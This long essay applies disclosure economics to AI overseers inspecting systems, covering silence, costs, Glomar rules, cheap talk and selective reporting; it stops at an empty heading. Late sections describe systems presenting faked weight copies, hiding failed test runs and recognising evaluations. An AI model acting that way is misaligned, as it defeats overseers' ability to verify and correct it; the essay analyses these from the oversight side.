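The equation has a simple solution in the inspection example if costs are unrelated to x. Systems with cost c are silent when x is between 0 and s + c. Averaging over all the silent systems gives s² = E[c²], as long as no system's threshold exceeds 1. Suppose half the systems have no cost and half have a cost of 0.2. The average cost is still 0.1, but silence is now worth 0.141 instead of 0.1, and 24% of systems are silent instead of 20%. Silence is worth more when costs are uncertain because some of the silent systems are fairly good ones with high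 costs. Bertomeu and colleagues find that uncertainty also raises the value of silence when costs are normally distributed, provided that the average cost is low enough or the uncertainty large enough.

They also estimated the model from company earnings forecasts, using 19,060 yearly observations. Managers often forecast disappointing earnings, although a fixed cost implies that they never publish news below some threshold. Random costs can explain these forecasts, because some managers lose little by disclosing or even benefit from it.

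The estimates are in standard deviations of earnings relative to what analysts expected. The average disclosure cost is 1.77, with a standard deviation of 4.04. If costs are normally distributed, about a third of managers have a negative cost, meaning they would gain from disclosing even if investors learned nothing good. The link between news and disclosure is weak. In the fitted model, the chance of a forecast is about 34% when earnings match expectations, 38% when they are one unit better and 30% when they are one unit worse. Investors' estimate of a silent firm's earnings is only 0.11 below what analysts expected.

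Silence in this market is only slightly bad news. But the estimated "cost" of disclosure includes anything that discourages a forecast. Its average is almost three times the standard deviation of managers' own expectations, which is too large to be a literal expense. The estimates also assume that costs are unrelated to the news. If the two are correlated, the data fit a range of possible costs.

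### When everyone discloses despite the cost

A positive cost doesn't always prevent full disclosure. Bertomeu and colleagues set the value of the worst type at zero and proved that an equilibrium with full disclosure exists exactly when no sender's cost exceeds its value. A fixed inspection cost of 0.1 fails this test because it exceeds the value of a system worth 0.05. But if the cost is lower for worse systems, every system may disclose.

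In each row below, the cost averages 0.1 across all systems, and only its relation to trustworthiness changes.

| Which systems lose more by disclosing | Cost | Share silent | Value of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy ones | 0.2 × (1 − x) | 29% | 0.14 |
| All lose the same | 0.1 | 20% | 0.1 |
| More trustworthy ones | 0.2 × x | 0% | 0 |

Disclosure costs that fall mainly on trustworthy systems do not excuse silence. A system at 0.9 loses 0.18 by disclosing but gains far more than that. Systems near 0 lose almost nothing, so they disclose too, and unraveling is complete. Whether silence can be excused depends on the cost to systems near the bottom, because for them even a modest cost can outweigh the gain from disclosing.

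The result changes if the cost exceeds half of x. At a cost of 0.6 × x, full disclosure is still an equilibrium, but so is universal silence, because even the best system would keep only 0.4 after inspection, less than the 0.5 it gets when all are silent. Bertomeu and colleagues note that this proportional case has the same mathematics as Akerlof's market for lemons, where owners either keep an asset and lose part of its value, or sell it at a price that doesn't depend on its quality.

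To choose between such equilibria, they use a test like Gieczewski and Titova's, in which senders may propose a more favorable reading of silence. Only the equilibrium with the highest value of silence can pass, so full disclosure fails whenever an equilibrium with some silence exists. In one of their examples, a fixed cost of 3 allows three equilibria, with silence worth about 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8. The test rules out the first two, including the odd case at 3.7, where a higher cost leads to *more* disclosure.

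The shape of the distribution can also lead everyone to disclose despite a cost. With a fixed cost, the sender at the threshold must be better than the average silent sender by exactly that cost. In the uniform example this gap is t/2, which shrinks to zero near the bottom, so every small cost has a matching threshold. Bertomeu and colleagues contrast this with a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal and no worst type. Below its middle, the gap is always 1 in their units. If the cost is less than 1, no threshold works and everyone discloses. However bad a sender's news is, the senders below it are on average so much worse that disclosing is worth the cost.

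Trustworthiness on a scale from 0 to 1 can't have a long tail. But if an overseer cares about potential harm, and a few systems could do vastly more of it than the rest, a moderate inspection cost would be a weak justification for silence.

The third route to full disclosure involves spending money without proving anything. Suppose a sender can publicly spend any amount. If it spends at least c, the receiver can verify its type, and if it spends less, the receiver sees only the amount. In one equilibrium, senders with x above c pay for verification, and each of the others spends exactly its own x. The receiver believes that an unverified sender is worth what it spent, so every such sender nets zero and can't gain by spending a different amount.

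If disclosure costs 0.1, a system of type 0.04 would visibly waste 0.04, and the overseer would grant it 0.04. The overseer learns every system's type, but average spending rises from 0.08 to 0.095, and systems below 0.2 end up worse off than when they could stay silent. This equilibrium is also fragile, because systems below 0.1 are indifferent between wasting any amounts under 0.1, yet each must choose the amount equal to its type. Bertomeu and colleagues themselves doubt that senders would naturally settle on such an outcome when the costs are large.

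### Evidence that goes out of date

In one recent model, by contrast, any positive cost rules out full disclosure. Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha (2026), in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, consider agents who observed a changing quantity at different times. Only the agent knows how old its information is, and it can pay to certify the age. Customers value fresher information because it gives better forecasts.

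The quantity tends to return to its long-run average, so an old observation eventually provides almost no information about its present value. In a numerical example, information is worth 1 when new and loses 36% of its remaining value each period, leaving 0.107 after five periods and 0.069 after six. If certification costs 0.1, an agent with six-period-old information won't pay for it, even if customers assume that a silent agent's information is worthless. When each agent has a 25% chance of an update each period, there are two threshold equilibria. Agents certify information up to three periods old in one (68% of agents) and up to four periods old in the other (76%).

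This is consistent with Bertomeu and colleagues. Certification costs the same at every age, and as information gets older, its value approaches a floor but never reaches it. Some agents are therefore always so close to the floor that certification would cost them more than they could gain. The same is true in the uniform example. The exceptions above need either costs that shrink for bad types or a distribution with no floor.

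An AI developer could face a similar choice about old test results. If a model has changed a lot since its last inspection, proving that it was inspected two years ago rather than three may not be worth the expense. The developer's silence would then be evidence that the results are old, but not of exactly how old.

### What inspection might cost an AI system or its developer

The most obvious cost is the audit itself, which takes staff time, computing power and secure access for the inspectors. This cost depends mainly on the system's size and complexity, which may have little to do with its trustworthiness, so the fixed-cost result is a reasonable guide. How many systems stay silent depends on the cost of the audit relative to the value of the authority at stake. If an audit costs 1% of what full authority is worth, only systems below 0.02 stay silent, and refusal is almost as damaging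 as when inspection is free. The same audit might cost a small developer 20% of what it could gain, so systems up to 0.4 would stay silent.

Inspectors could also learn about a developer's training methods or unreleased products, and a leak would help competitors. This risk is close to the proprietary cost in Verrecchia's model. Zhu suggests that such costs may fall over time, which could explain why some companies report late. Similarly, a developer might refuse an inspection this year and accept one next year, once its methods are no longer new, even though the system's trustworthiness hasn't changed.

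Delay is costly if a system can't be used until the inspection ends, especially if rivals are releasing theirs. Inspectors might take longer over systems that show signs of trouble, so delay would cost the less trustworthy ones more. As the comparison above showed, this leads to more silence than an equal cost for everyone would, and makes silence a slightly better sign.

The developer bears most of these costs. The AI system doesn't pay the auditors or own the trade secrets, though it might lose operating time or have exploitable weaknesses exposed. If the system itself refuses to disclose, the developer's costs explain the refusal only if the system cares about them.

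Secrets are the most likely reason for disclosure costs to be larger for the trustworthy. The developer with the best methods for making systems trustworthy may have the most to lose if others copy them. In *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined*, Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor (2020) study a related situation, in which more serious information problems come with higher disclosure costs.

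If the cost of disclosure rises only moderately with trustworthiness, everyone may still disclose, as in the example with a cost of 0.2 × x. But the best systems will stay silent if their secrets are worth more to them than any authority they could gain. Suppose this is true of every system above 0.8 and that inspection is free for the rest. The top fifth then stay silent, and so do the systems below about 0.43, which benefit from being confused with them. Only the systems in between disclose. A silent system is rated at about 0.43, even though nearly a third of the silent systems are in the top fifth.

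Suijs (2001), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Risk Sharing*, found a more extreme pattern, in which firms disclose relatively bad news and withhold relatively good news. In the model, two firms compete for an investor's money, and each knows its own return but not whether its rival's is higher. When returns are good, the investor will put money into both firms anyway, so a firm that discloses may reveal that it is the weaker of the two. When returns are poor, a silent firm may lose the investor to an outside option, so disclosure is worth the risk. Full disclosure is always another possible equilibrium if the investor can commit to assuming the worst about silence. An AI developer whose systems an overseer already trusts could have a similar reason to avoid a direct comparison.

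An overseer therefore needs to know roughly what inspection costs and who pays. It can't just ask, because a claim that inspection is too expensive is cheap talk unless the overseer can check it. But it can subsidize inspection. If it pays half of a fixed cost of 0.1, the value of silence falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and half of the systems that had refused inspection now accept it.

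## When a silent system may be unable or forbidden to disclose

Subsidizing inspection doesn't help a system that couldn't accept it even for free. Some systems may have no evidence to disclose, and others may be forbidden to disclose any. If the overseer can't distinguish these systems from ones that chose silence, it has to grant all of them the same authority.

Economists call this problem *uncertain endowment*, meaning that the receiver doesn't know whether the sender has any evidence to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, wanted to explain why managers withhold earnings forecasts that would move the share price if released but wouldn't help competitors or otherwise change the firm's later earnings. If investors don't know whether a manager has a forecast, a manager with a bad one can stay silent and pass for one with none. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure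 when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the idea mathematically and found that managers disclose only some of their news.

### How much benefit of the doubt silence gets

Let q be the chance that a system cannot prove anything about itself, and suppose for now that q does not depend on the system's x. Every other system can disclose for free and does so if its x is above s, the value of silence, so s is also the disclosure threshold.

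Two groups are silent. A fraction q of all systems can't disclose, and their average x is 0.5. A further fraction (1 − q)s could disclose but have an x below s, and their average is s/2. Since s must be the average of both groups together, the amount by which the first group exceeds s has to balance the amount by which the second falls short:

q(1/2 − s) = (1 − q)s × s/2.

Jiang gives the equivalent condition for any distribution. In the uniform case it rearranges to s² = q(1 − s)², and taking square roots gives

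s = √q / (1 + √q).

The share of all systems that are silent is √q, and the share of silent systems that are hiding something is 1 − √q.

| Chance of having no proof (q) | Value of silence and threshold | Share of systems silent | Share of the silent that are hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.81 | 0.47 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.04 | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
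| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1% | 99% |

The overseer can't justify a lower value for silence by being more suspicious. At q = 0.25, suppose it suspects every system below 0.6 of hiding if it can. Silence is then worth 0.37, up from 0.33, because the systems this adds are better than the average silent system. If the overseer suspects only systems below 0.1, silence is worth 0.40, because many low-value systems are left out. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Not Only What but also When*, use a general form of this "minimum principle", which they credit to Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer.

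Adding a disclosure cost to uncertain endowment therefore makes less difference than one might expect. Bertomeu and colleagues show how to combine the two in one equation. With q = 0.25 and a cost of 0.1, the share of silent systems rises from 50% to 58%, but the value of silence rises only from 0.333 to 0.341. This is because the cost silences systems with x between 0.33 and 0.44, which are only slightly better than the average system that was already silent.

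### Who pays for the doubt

At q = 0.25, half of the silent systems are hiding something and the other half can't disclose. The overseer would grant a system 0.5 if it knew that the system couldn't disclose. Instead it grants 0.33, though the system has done nothing wrong. Even a system at 0.9 gets 0.33 if it can't prove its value.

The hiding systems gain exactly what the systems that have to stay silent lose. They average 0.17 and get 0.33, so they gain 0.17 on average, and the two groups are the same size in this case. A high q therefore helps untrustworthy systems that could have disclosed, while hurting those that had no choice.

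A system can't escape the penalty by saying that it has no evidence, because a system with bad evidence would say the same. Guttman and colleagues follow Dye in assuming that uninformed managers can't prove they have no information. If the overseer could check the excuse, systems with a genuine excuse would get 0.5, and unraveling would proceed as before among the rest. So an overseer worried about unfairness may do better to find ways to verify excuses than to treat all silence leniently.

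Silence is damning only when q is very close to zero. It is worth less than 0.05 only if fewer than one system in 361 is unable or forbidden to disclose, and less than 0.01 only if fewer than about one in 9,800 is. At these levels, halving the value of silence requires cutting q to roughly a quarter of its previous value. An overseer that starts out 99% sure a system can disclose is still right to value a silent system at 0.09, even though nine out of ten silent systems are hiding something.

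The chance of a genuine excuse, q, can change over time. Jiang notes that managers are more likely to have information as an earnings announcement approaches, so they disclose more bad news then. For AI systems, q might likewise fall as inspection methods spread or as similar systems disclose. When a developer refuses inspection, observers value its system at 0.47 if q is 0.81, but at 0.17 once q has fallen to 0.04.

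Bad news from elsewhere can also lead a sender to disclose evidence it has been withholding, as Jung and Kwon pointed out. At q = 0.25, a system with x = 0.3 stays silent because the overseer estimates a silent system's x at 0.33. Suppose an accident then shows the overseer that the system's x is no higher than 0.5. The estimate for silence falls to 0.17, so the system discloses its 0.3 to show that x is higher than the overseer now expects. If the evidence predates the accident, the disclosure also proves that the system had been withholding it.

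An overseer may have reason to think better of late disclosure than of prompt disclosure. In a model by Guttman and colleagues, a manager may receive up to two pieces of information over two periods. If the manager discloses only one, investors value the firm more highly when the disclosure came in the second period than in the first. A manager who was silent in the first period can't have been holding a second piece that was good enough to publish on its own. This rules out some of the ways the manager could still be hiding something, so investors think it more likely that there is nothing else to show.

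The unraveling argument depends on the sender wanting to raise the receiver's opinion. In *A Theory of Investors' Disclosure*, Gao and Lu (2024) consider investors who can bet on a rise or a fall in a company's share price before publishing what they know. If they say nothing, the price doesn't move and they earn nothing. They therefore always disclose their first piece of evidence, even though nobody else knew they had it. But they may withhold a further piece that would reduce the first one's impact. Outside researchers who gain attention from any striking result about an AI system, good or bad, may have similar incentives. If so, their silence is weaker evidence of bad news than a developer's.

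### Why an AI system might have nothing to show

A system may not know its own dispositions, such as how it would behave in a situation it has never encountered, so it has nothing to report, like Dye's manager without a forecast. But ignorance alone gives it little reason to refuse inspection. A system that doesn't know its x can expect an inspection to find 0.5 on average, while silence is worth less than 0.5 whenever some systems can disclose. The ignorant system should therefore accept, unless it fears a bad result much more than it values a good one. If ignorance were the only obstacle, every ignorant system would accept inspection, and silence among the systems that did know their x would unravel as before.

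Lack of technical means is a better excuse. If nobody has invented an inspection that works, q is 1, and an overseer can't infer anything about a system from its silence. If a method then becomes available for only some designs, and the overseer can't tell which, the systems that still can't prove anything get less authority than before, even though they haven't changed.

The formula also assumes that inability is unrelated to trustworthiness, which may well be false. Suppose half of all systems can't prove anything. If they are a random half, silence is worth 0.41. But careless developers might be less likely to build the tools that inspection needs, so worse systems would lack proof more often. If a system's chance of lacking it is 1 − x, silence is worth only 0.32. The best systems might instead be the hardest to inspect. If the chance is x, silence is worth 0.48. Half of the systems have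 a genuine excuse in each case, so an overseer needs to know which kinds of system tend to lack proof as well as how many do.

Finally, a developer may forbid its system to reveal anything. For the system, this has the same effect as having no evidence, and the formula applies if q includes the chance of such an order. But if the developer gave the order after seeing bad test results, the order is a way of hiding them. If it gave the same order to every system before building any of them, the order is unrelated to how this one turned out. An overseer that hears "I am not allowed to say" should ask when the developer made the rule and what it knew then.

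### Rules of silence made in advance

A standing rule of silence has the same mathematical effect as an inability to disclose. Suppose a quarter of systems are under a rule fixed before anyone knew their x, and the others are free to speak. If the overseer can check which systems are under the rule, it should assign those systems a value of 0.5 when they are silent, because the rule applies regardless of x. If it can't check, any silent system can claim to be under the rule, so the overseer should value silence at 0.33, as it would whenever q = 0.25.

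If a system adopts a rule against disclosure *after* learning its x, unraveling proceeds as if there were no rule, because adopting the rule is another way to stay silent.

The best-known standing rule is the "Glomar" response, in which a US government agency neither confirms nor denies that it has the records someone has requested. According to *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from OGIS, the federal office that helps resolve disputes over such requests, the response began with a Soviet submarine that sank in the Pacific in 1968. The CIA built a ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, to recover the wreck, and used undersea mining as a cover story. After newspapers revealed the operation in 1975, a journalist asked for records. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that any existed, but that if they did, they would be classified.

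Agencies use the Glomar response in ways that help keep it uninformative. OGIS explains that an agency giving one ordinarily doesn't search for the records first, so the reply can't depend on what a search would have found. The CIA also lists ten subjects on which it will always respond this way, including covert relationships and its budget. Giving the same response whether or not records exist also protects private individuals, because if an agency refused to answer only when it had a criminal file on someone, its refusal would reveal the file's existence.

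The US military has a similar rule for nuclear weapons. Department of Defense policy is to neither confirm nor deny their presence at any location, even when the location seems known or obvious. Answering in the obvious cases would make refusal more informative in the others. The exceptions depend on events, not on whether the answer is welcome. The Federation of American Scientists' *Exceptions to the "No Comment" Rule on Nuclear Weapons* notes that officials have to confirm the presence *or* absence of weapons after a nuclear accident in the United States.

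Sometimes even a refusal to confirm or deny would reveal too much. According to a Department of Justice guide, US law instead provides special exclusions for a few exceptionally sensitive law enforcement records, under which an agency could reply that no responsive records exist. For more than twenty-five years, the Department followed guidance that every agency that might use an exclusion should phrase all its replies consistently, because a careful reader might otherwise have spotted the unusual wording.

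### How far consistent silence can go

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Meta-Honesty* examines whether a person could use Glomar responses to avoid ever lying. Suppose you hid a fugitive last night and a friend asks what you were doing. Saying that you can't confirm or deny anything reveals that something happened, unless you also say it after ordinary evenings. Yudkowsky concludes that, to be consistent, you would have to respond this way whenever you might have had something to hide, which is so often that you could hardly ever answer a question.

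Even a slightly inconsistent policy of refusing to answer can reveal a lot. Suppose a man hides a fugitive one night in a thousand and always refuses to discuss those nights. If he also refuses to discuss 1% of his ordinary nights, a refusal raises the chance that he was hiding someone from 0.1% to about 9%. A refusal is uninformative only if he refuses equally often for both kinds of night.

Yudkowsky's other objection is that the listener may not know about the policy. Federal agents who have never met you won't be swayed if you tell them you always answer this way. Glomar responses can still work on narrow subjects where people expect them, such as the essay's examples of whether a submarine carries nuclear weapons or whether someone secretly wrote a particular book. An AI system could probably follow such a policy about its developer's confidential instructions, but it wouldn't be of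 much use if it did so about everything that bears on its trustworthiness.

The essay proposes being at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and completely honest about when you would lie. An overseer could likewise ask a system in advance which questions it would refuse to answer whatever the truth was. The system can describe this policy without revealing anything about the particular case, and the essay warns against using these general questions to probe for details. But a system's description of its policy is cheap talk unless the overseer can compare it with what the system does.

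### The temptation to break the rule

The main objection to a standing rule of silence is that the best types have an incentive to break it. Even if the rule covers every system, those above 0.5 would gain by disclosing, and once they do, unraveling begins. The rule was fair before any system knew its x, but that fairness gives a system that now knows its x is 0.9 no reason to comply.

A penalty for breaking the rule has the same effect as a disclosure cost. It has to be at least 0.5 to keep everyone silent, and at 0.1 only the bottom fifth obey. A weakly enforced rule therefore does little to help the systems that obey it. A developer might be able to enforce silence more firmly, since it controls what its systems can send and who can examine them. But nothing similar stops the developer from publishing good results itself. If it publishes results for every system above 0.8, silence from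 the others is worth 0.4, and publishing those above 0.6 lowers it to 0.3.

The US Navy removed nuclear weapons from its surface ships in 1992, but a rule prevented it from giving this reassuring news about any particular ship. The Federation of American Scientists' *Navy Personnel Ordered Not To Discuss Public Nuclear Policy* describes an instruction that ordered personnel not to tell anyone that the ships carried no nuclear weapons, even though the same instruction stated publicly that it was US policy not to deploy them there.

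This compromise keeps the rule formally intact but reveals most of the good news, and it could cause difficulties if the news changes. Larsen and Wirtz (2025), in *Neither Confirm Nor Deny*, note that the United States plans to return a nuclear cruise missile to sea, and ask whether the Navy should change what it says. If the Navy stopped adding that current policy doesn't call for nuclear weapons at sea, people would presumably notice. A developer would be in the same position if it regularly announced that its systems had passed some test and then stopped commenting.

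### The right to silence

Criminal law leaves the sender free to speak but restricts what the receiver may infer from silence. In the United States, a jury generally may not treat a suspect's refusal to answer police questions as evidence of guilt. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham objected that only the guilty benefit from a right to silence, since an innocent person wants to explain. Seidmann and Stein (2000), in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, agree that innocent suspects nearly always talk, but argue that the right still helps them because it gives guilty suspects an alternative to lying.

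Suppose that 50 innocent and 50 guilty suspects have no way to support their stories. If silence counts against them, all the guilty might claim to be innocent, and half of the claims of innocence would be true. If the right to silence persuades 40 of the guilty to say nothing, 50 of the remaining 60 claims, or 83%, are true. Seidmann and Stein compare the innocent suspect, who benefits when the guilty stay silent, to a nonsmoker who likes the smell of other people's cigarettes and so would oppose a ban on smoking.

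In their model, a truthful witness has met the suspect once, either at the crime or on one of several innocent occasions, but can't distinguish the crime from one particular innocent occasion. A guilty suspect can be acquitted only by claiming to have met the witness on that occasion, but doesn't know which occasion it is. A wrong guess exposes the lie, so silence may be safer if the jury can't hold it against the suspect. The right to silence has this effect only when the other evidence is of intermediate strength. Innocent suspects don't need the help when that evidence is weak, and guilty suspects prefer to confess when it is strong.

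Bentham's objection is correct once a suspect has stayed silent. If only guilty suspects stay silent, a silent suspect is guilty, and convicting them harms no innocent person. Seidmann and Stein reply that suspects would behave differently if juries reasoned this way. The right to silence, like a Glomar rule, has to be judged by its effect on everyone who might be questioned, before anyone knows what they will say.

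An innocent suspect with an unbreakable alibi doesn't need the right to silence, and in the inspection example every system that can accept inspection has the equivalent of such an alibi. The argument for the right is more relevant to systems that can only describe themselves. If an overseer punishes silence severely, an untrustworthy system may invent a reassuring account, and the overseer will then have to discount true accounts from systems that can't prove them.

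*The Benefits of a Right to Silence for the Innocent* (Leshem 2009) argues that innocent suspects sometimes benefit from staying silent themselves. An honest suspect may misremember something, or fail to back up a true alibi, and the prosecution can then use the contradiction. In Leshem's model, such a suspect does better to stay silent if their own statement is more likely to go wrong than other evidence is to incriminate them. An AI system that was unsure of its own dispositions could have a similar reason not to make claims about them. Leshem also describes a 2005 model by Mialon that is closer to Dye's, in which a defendant may have no exonerating evidence to present and the right to silence prevents the jury from convicting them for presenting none.

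The protection makes the receiver's decisions less accurate. Leshem finds that juries do worse overall when the right changes what suspects do. In the inspection example, suppose q is 0.25 and the overseer promises to grant every silent system 0.5, so that those with no means of proof lose nothing. Every system below 0.5 that could disclose then stays silent too. These systems make up 60% of the silent group, whose average x is only 0.35. The overseer's expected loss rises from 0.037 to 0.052.

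Evidence about how suspects behave is disputed. Most suspects talk to the police, which critics see as a problem for the theory that rational guilty suspects stay silent. Stein (2008) responds to critics in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, defending the theory on empirical and methodological grounds. Seidmann (2005), in *The Effects of a Right to Silence*, reports that the best data reject competing models but not the model in which the right protects innocent suspects who tell the truth.

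Any such right depends on the receiver keeping its promise. An overseer that has promised 0.5 for silence knows the silent systems average 0.35, so it will be tempted to grant them less. *The Miranda Right to Silence in Criminal Trial* (2005), a theoretical analysis of the American rule, finds that the right changes how often defendants stay silent only if they are completely confident that the court will respect it. Otherwise, guilty defendants prefer to claim innocence along with everyone else. An AI system might have even less reason for confidence, since it may be unable to find out whether its silence affected how much authority it received or how its developer later retrained it.

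## When the evidence cannot be fully checked

If the overseer can't inspect the systems, each system can only describe itself. Such cheap talk conveys nothing when every system wants as much authority as it can get, so the overseer grants each one 0.5 whatever it says.

Silence is uninformative too. The overseer could announce that it will treat silent systems as being at 0, but then every system would say something, and the overseer would still learn nothing about any of them. Wolitzky (2024) calls this outcome a *babbling equilibrium* in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT slides on cheap talk, and notes that every cheap-talk game has one. Unless systems can back their words with visible waste, as in the costly equilibrium described earlier, silence is bad news only if better systems could have said something that worse ones couldn't.

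Words alone can convey some information when the two sides' preferences partly agree. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that the sender then reveals only which of several ranges its type falls in, and that the receiver can learn more when their preferences are closer. In the earlier example, where the sender wants an action 1/20 above its type, the ranges met at 2/15 and 7/15. A sender at one of these boundaries is indifferent between the statements for the ranges on either side. At 2/15, those statements lead to actions of 0.067 and 0.3, and the sender wants 0.183, halfway between them. Each range is 0.2 longer than the one below it, so the highest claims are the vaguest. If the sender wants an action 1/4 or more above its type, its statements convey no information.

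Silence could mean any of the three ranges in that example. A silent sender gets 0.067 only if both sides share the convention that silence means the lowest range.

Wolitzky also describes an exception, from work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, for senders with two traits. A seller has two products, and a buyer will take at most one. The buyer can believe the seller about which is better, because the seller doesn't care which one sells. Saying which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. An overseer might likewise believe a system that says it is more reliable at coding than at medical advice. But Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust, since even a slight preference for one job could determine what the system says.

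### Evidence that shows only a range

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places verifiable disclosure and cheap talk at opposite ends of a continuum. Much of the evidence about AI systems probably lies in between. One common kind is *coarse evidence*, which narrows the type to a range without identifying it.

Suppose a free test can prove only that x is at least 0.5. Systems above 0.5 show that they passed, and the overseer values them at 0.75, the middle of their range. The silent systems lie between 0 and 0.5, so the overseer values them at 0.25. Unraveling stops there. A system at 0.9 would gain from distinguishing itself from one at 0.55, and a system at 0.45 from one at 0.05, but the test gives neither a way to do so.

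Unraveling goes further when there are more pass marks, because each system shows the highest mark it has reached. If the marks are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and a system proves only that it is above 0.5, observers can infer that it is below 0.75.

| Pass marks | Value of silence | Overseer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.021 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.005 |
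| Every tenth | 0.05 | 0.0008 |

Even a single pass mark removes three-quarters of the overseer's loss. Disclosure costs can also deter fewer systems when the evidence is coarse than when it is exact. A cost of 0.1 kept a fifth of all systems silent under exact inspection. With one pass mark, showing a pass is worth 0.5 more than silence to every system that has one, so the same cost needn't deter any of them.

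It matters who chooses the pass mark. In the earlier access decision with a bar of 0.6, a mark of 0.5 admits half of all systems and a mark of 0.2 admits 80%, so developers would prefer the lower mark. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) shows that when the receiver has only two options and there are enough different types of sender, the sender can do as well with such truthful but vague messages as by committing to a disclosure policy in advance.

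### When the developer chooses what to find out

In the pass-mark example, each system already knows its x, but a developer often doesn't know how safe its system is and decides how thoroughly to find out. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) studies a sender who secretly chooses what to learn and then reports to a receiver who can check some claims. If the sender can prove anything better than what the receiver already believed, in every equilibrium the receiver assumes each message comes from the lowest type able to send it.

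Suppose everyone initially thinks a system has a one-in-three chance of being safe. An auditor will certify that the chance is at least 50% if the developer's evidence supports that, but nobody can see how the developer tested. If the overseer took the certificate to mean an 80% chance, the developer could run a demanding test that either raises the estimate to 80% or shows the system to be unsafe, and it would earn the certificate 42% of the time. A laxer test that raises the estimate only to 50% would earn the same certificate 67% of the time. The developer would therefore use the laxer test, and the overseer, expecting this, should read the certificate as exactly 50%.

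Silence then means that the system failed even the lax test, so the overseer knows that it is unsafe and grants it nothing. The skeptical inference applies in full, even though the evidence is coarse. It doesn't apply in full when types are fixed, because systems can't place themselves exactly at the pass mark. Their passes are worth 0.75 on average, although the lowest type that passes is at 0.5.

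Escudé also finds that the receiver does best when only conclusive good news can be verified. A developer that gets no credit for showing a 50% or 80% chance that the news is good has a reason to test until it knows the answer. The result assumes that thorough testing is free and that conclusive proof exists. If an overseer of AI systems demanded proof that no test could supply, the developer would be no worse off if it ran no tests and disclosed nothing.

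### Showing only the best results

A developer that publishes a good result may have hidden several bad ones. Take the safety test from earlier, which 90% of better systems and 30% of worse ones pass, and suppose that the two kinds are equally common and that repeated runs are independent. A pass on a single run raises the chance that the system is a better one from 50% to 75%. But if the overseer knows that the developer ran the test five times, it can count every missing result as a failure. If the developer shows only one pass, the overseer can infer four failures, and the chance falls to about 0.1%.

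If the overseer thinks one run and five runs are equally likely, the developer can hide how many times it ran the test. Showing two passes would prove that it ran the test five times, so a developer with two or three passes out of five does better to show just one and be mistaken for a developer that ran a single test. Only those with four or five passes show them all. Showing a single pass then lowers the chance slightly, to 47%, and showing nothing lowers it to 10%.

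Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, model a sender who runs one test in public and may then run others in private and choose which of those results to show. If the receiver knows how many private tests are possible, the secrecy does no harm, because the sender can run that many uninformative tests and show all the results to prove it has hidden nothing.

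The damage comes from uncertainty about the number. In the paper's example, the receiver has three actions, which we can read as no access, limited access and full access. These are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the developer. The receiver grants limited access if the system has at least a 1/3 chance of being safe, and full access if the chance is at least 2/3. Suppose a quarter of systems are safe. The developer's best public test exposes a quarter of all systems as unsafe and leaves the rest with a 1/3 chance of being safe, just enough for limited access. The developer's average payoff is 1.5, compared with 0.75 if the test revealed everything.

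But a developer with limited access could now run a decisive test in private and publish the result only if it was good. If half of developers can do this, the absence of a follow-up lowers the chance that a system is safe from 1/3 to 1/5, and the overseer withdraws the system's access. The freedom to hide results therefore hurts the developer. Dai and colleagues proved that in cases like this, when the receiver is uncertain enough about how many tests were possible, no equilibrium gives the sender as much as it could get by promising to run no further tests. The problem doesn't arise if the developer has nothing to gain from more good news after the public test, for instance because its system already has full access.

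The main example is drug companies, which must register some trials in advance but can run others after a drug is approved. Of 4,209 trials that owed results to the US drug regulator in 2018 and 2019, only 40.9% met the one-year deadline. If AI tests were listed in a public register before anyone ran them, an overseer could treat a missing result as a bad one. Without a register, the overseer has to guess how many results are missing.

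### Whether the inspected copy is the real one

Opening a system's weights proves only what an inspector can read in them. If the inspector can tell only whether a system is above or below 0.5, a system at 0.95 that opens everything is valued at 0.75, the same as one at 0.55. Better tools for reading weights would raise the first system's value even if it disclosed nothing more.

The inspector must also know that the weights being inspected are the ones that will run. Work on programs that read each other's code usually assumes this. Advanced AI systems might find ways to prove it that people can't foresee, but also new ways to cheat.

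The possibility of fakes affects good results more than it affects silence. Suppose a fraction f of systems, good and bad alike, can present a fake copy with any x they like. If they all claimed a perfect 1, the overseer would discount that result heavily, so they spread their claims over the top of the scale until every result there earns the same amount, h. The genuine systems above h average (1 + h)/2, while the fakers average 1/2. For the two groups together to average h,

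(1 − f)(1 − h) × (1 − h)/2 = f(h − 1/2),

which gives h = 1/(1 + √f). If one system in a hundred can fake its copy, no inspection result is worth more than 0.91. If one in ten can, the limit is 0.76, and if all can, it is 0.5, as with cheap talk.

As long as some systems are genuine, silence is still worth 0, because fakers have no need to stay silent and genuine systems disclose for the usual reasons. The overseer's doubt, which raised the value of silence when some systems were unable to disclose, here lowers the value of proof. This hurts the genuine systems near the top.

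An inspector could reduce the doubt by reading the weights directly from the machine that runs the system, or a trusted third party could host the system and record any changes. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights, could show whether the inspected file matches the running one. None of these methods rules out copies elsewhere, including inactive ones.

Inspectors can also run a copy of the model to see how it behaves, but even a genuine copy may provide poor evidence because it may recognize the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model voiced awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo didn't think the low rates of misbehavior it saw were substantial evidence either way.

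### What models say about themselves

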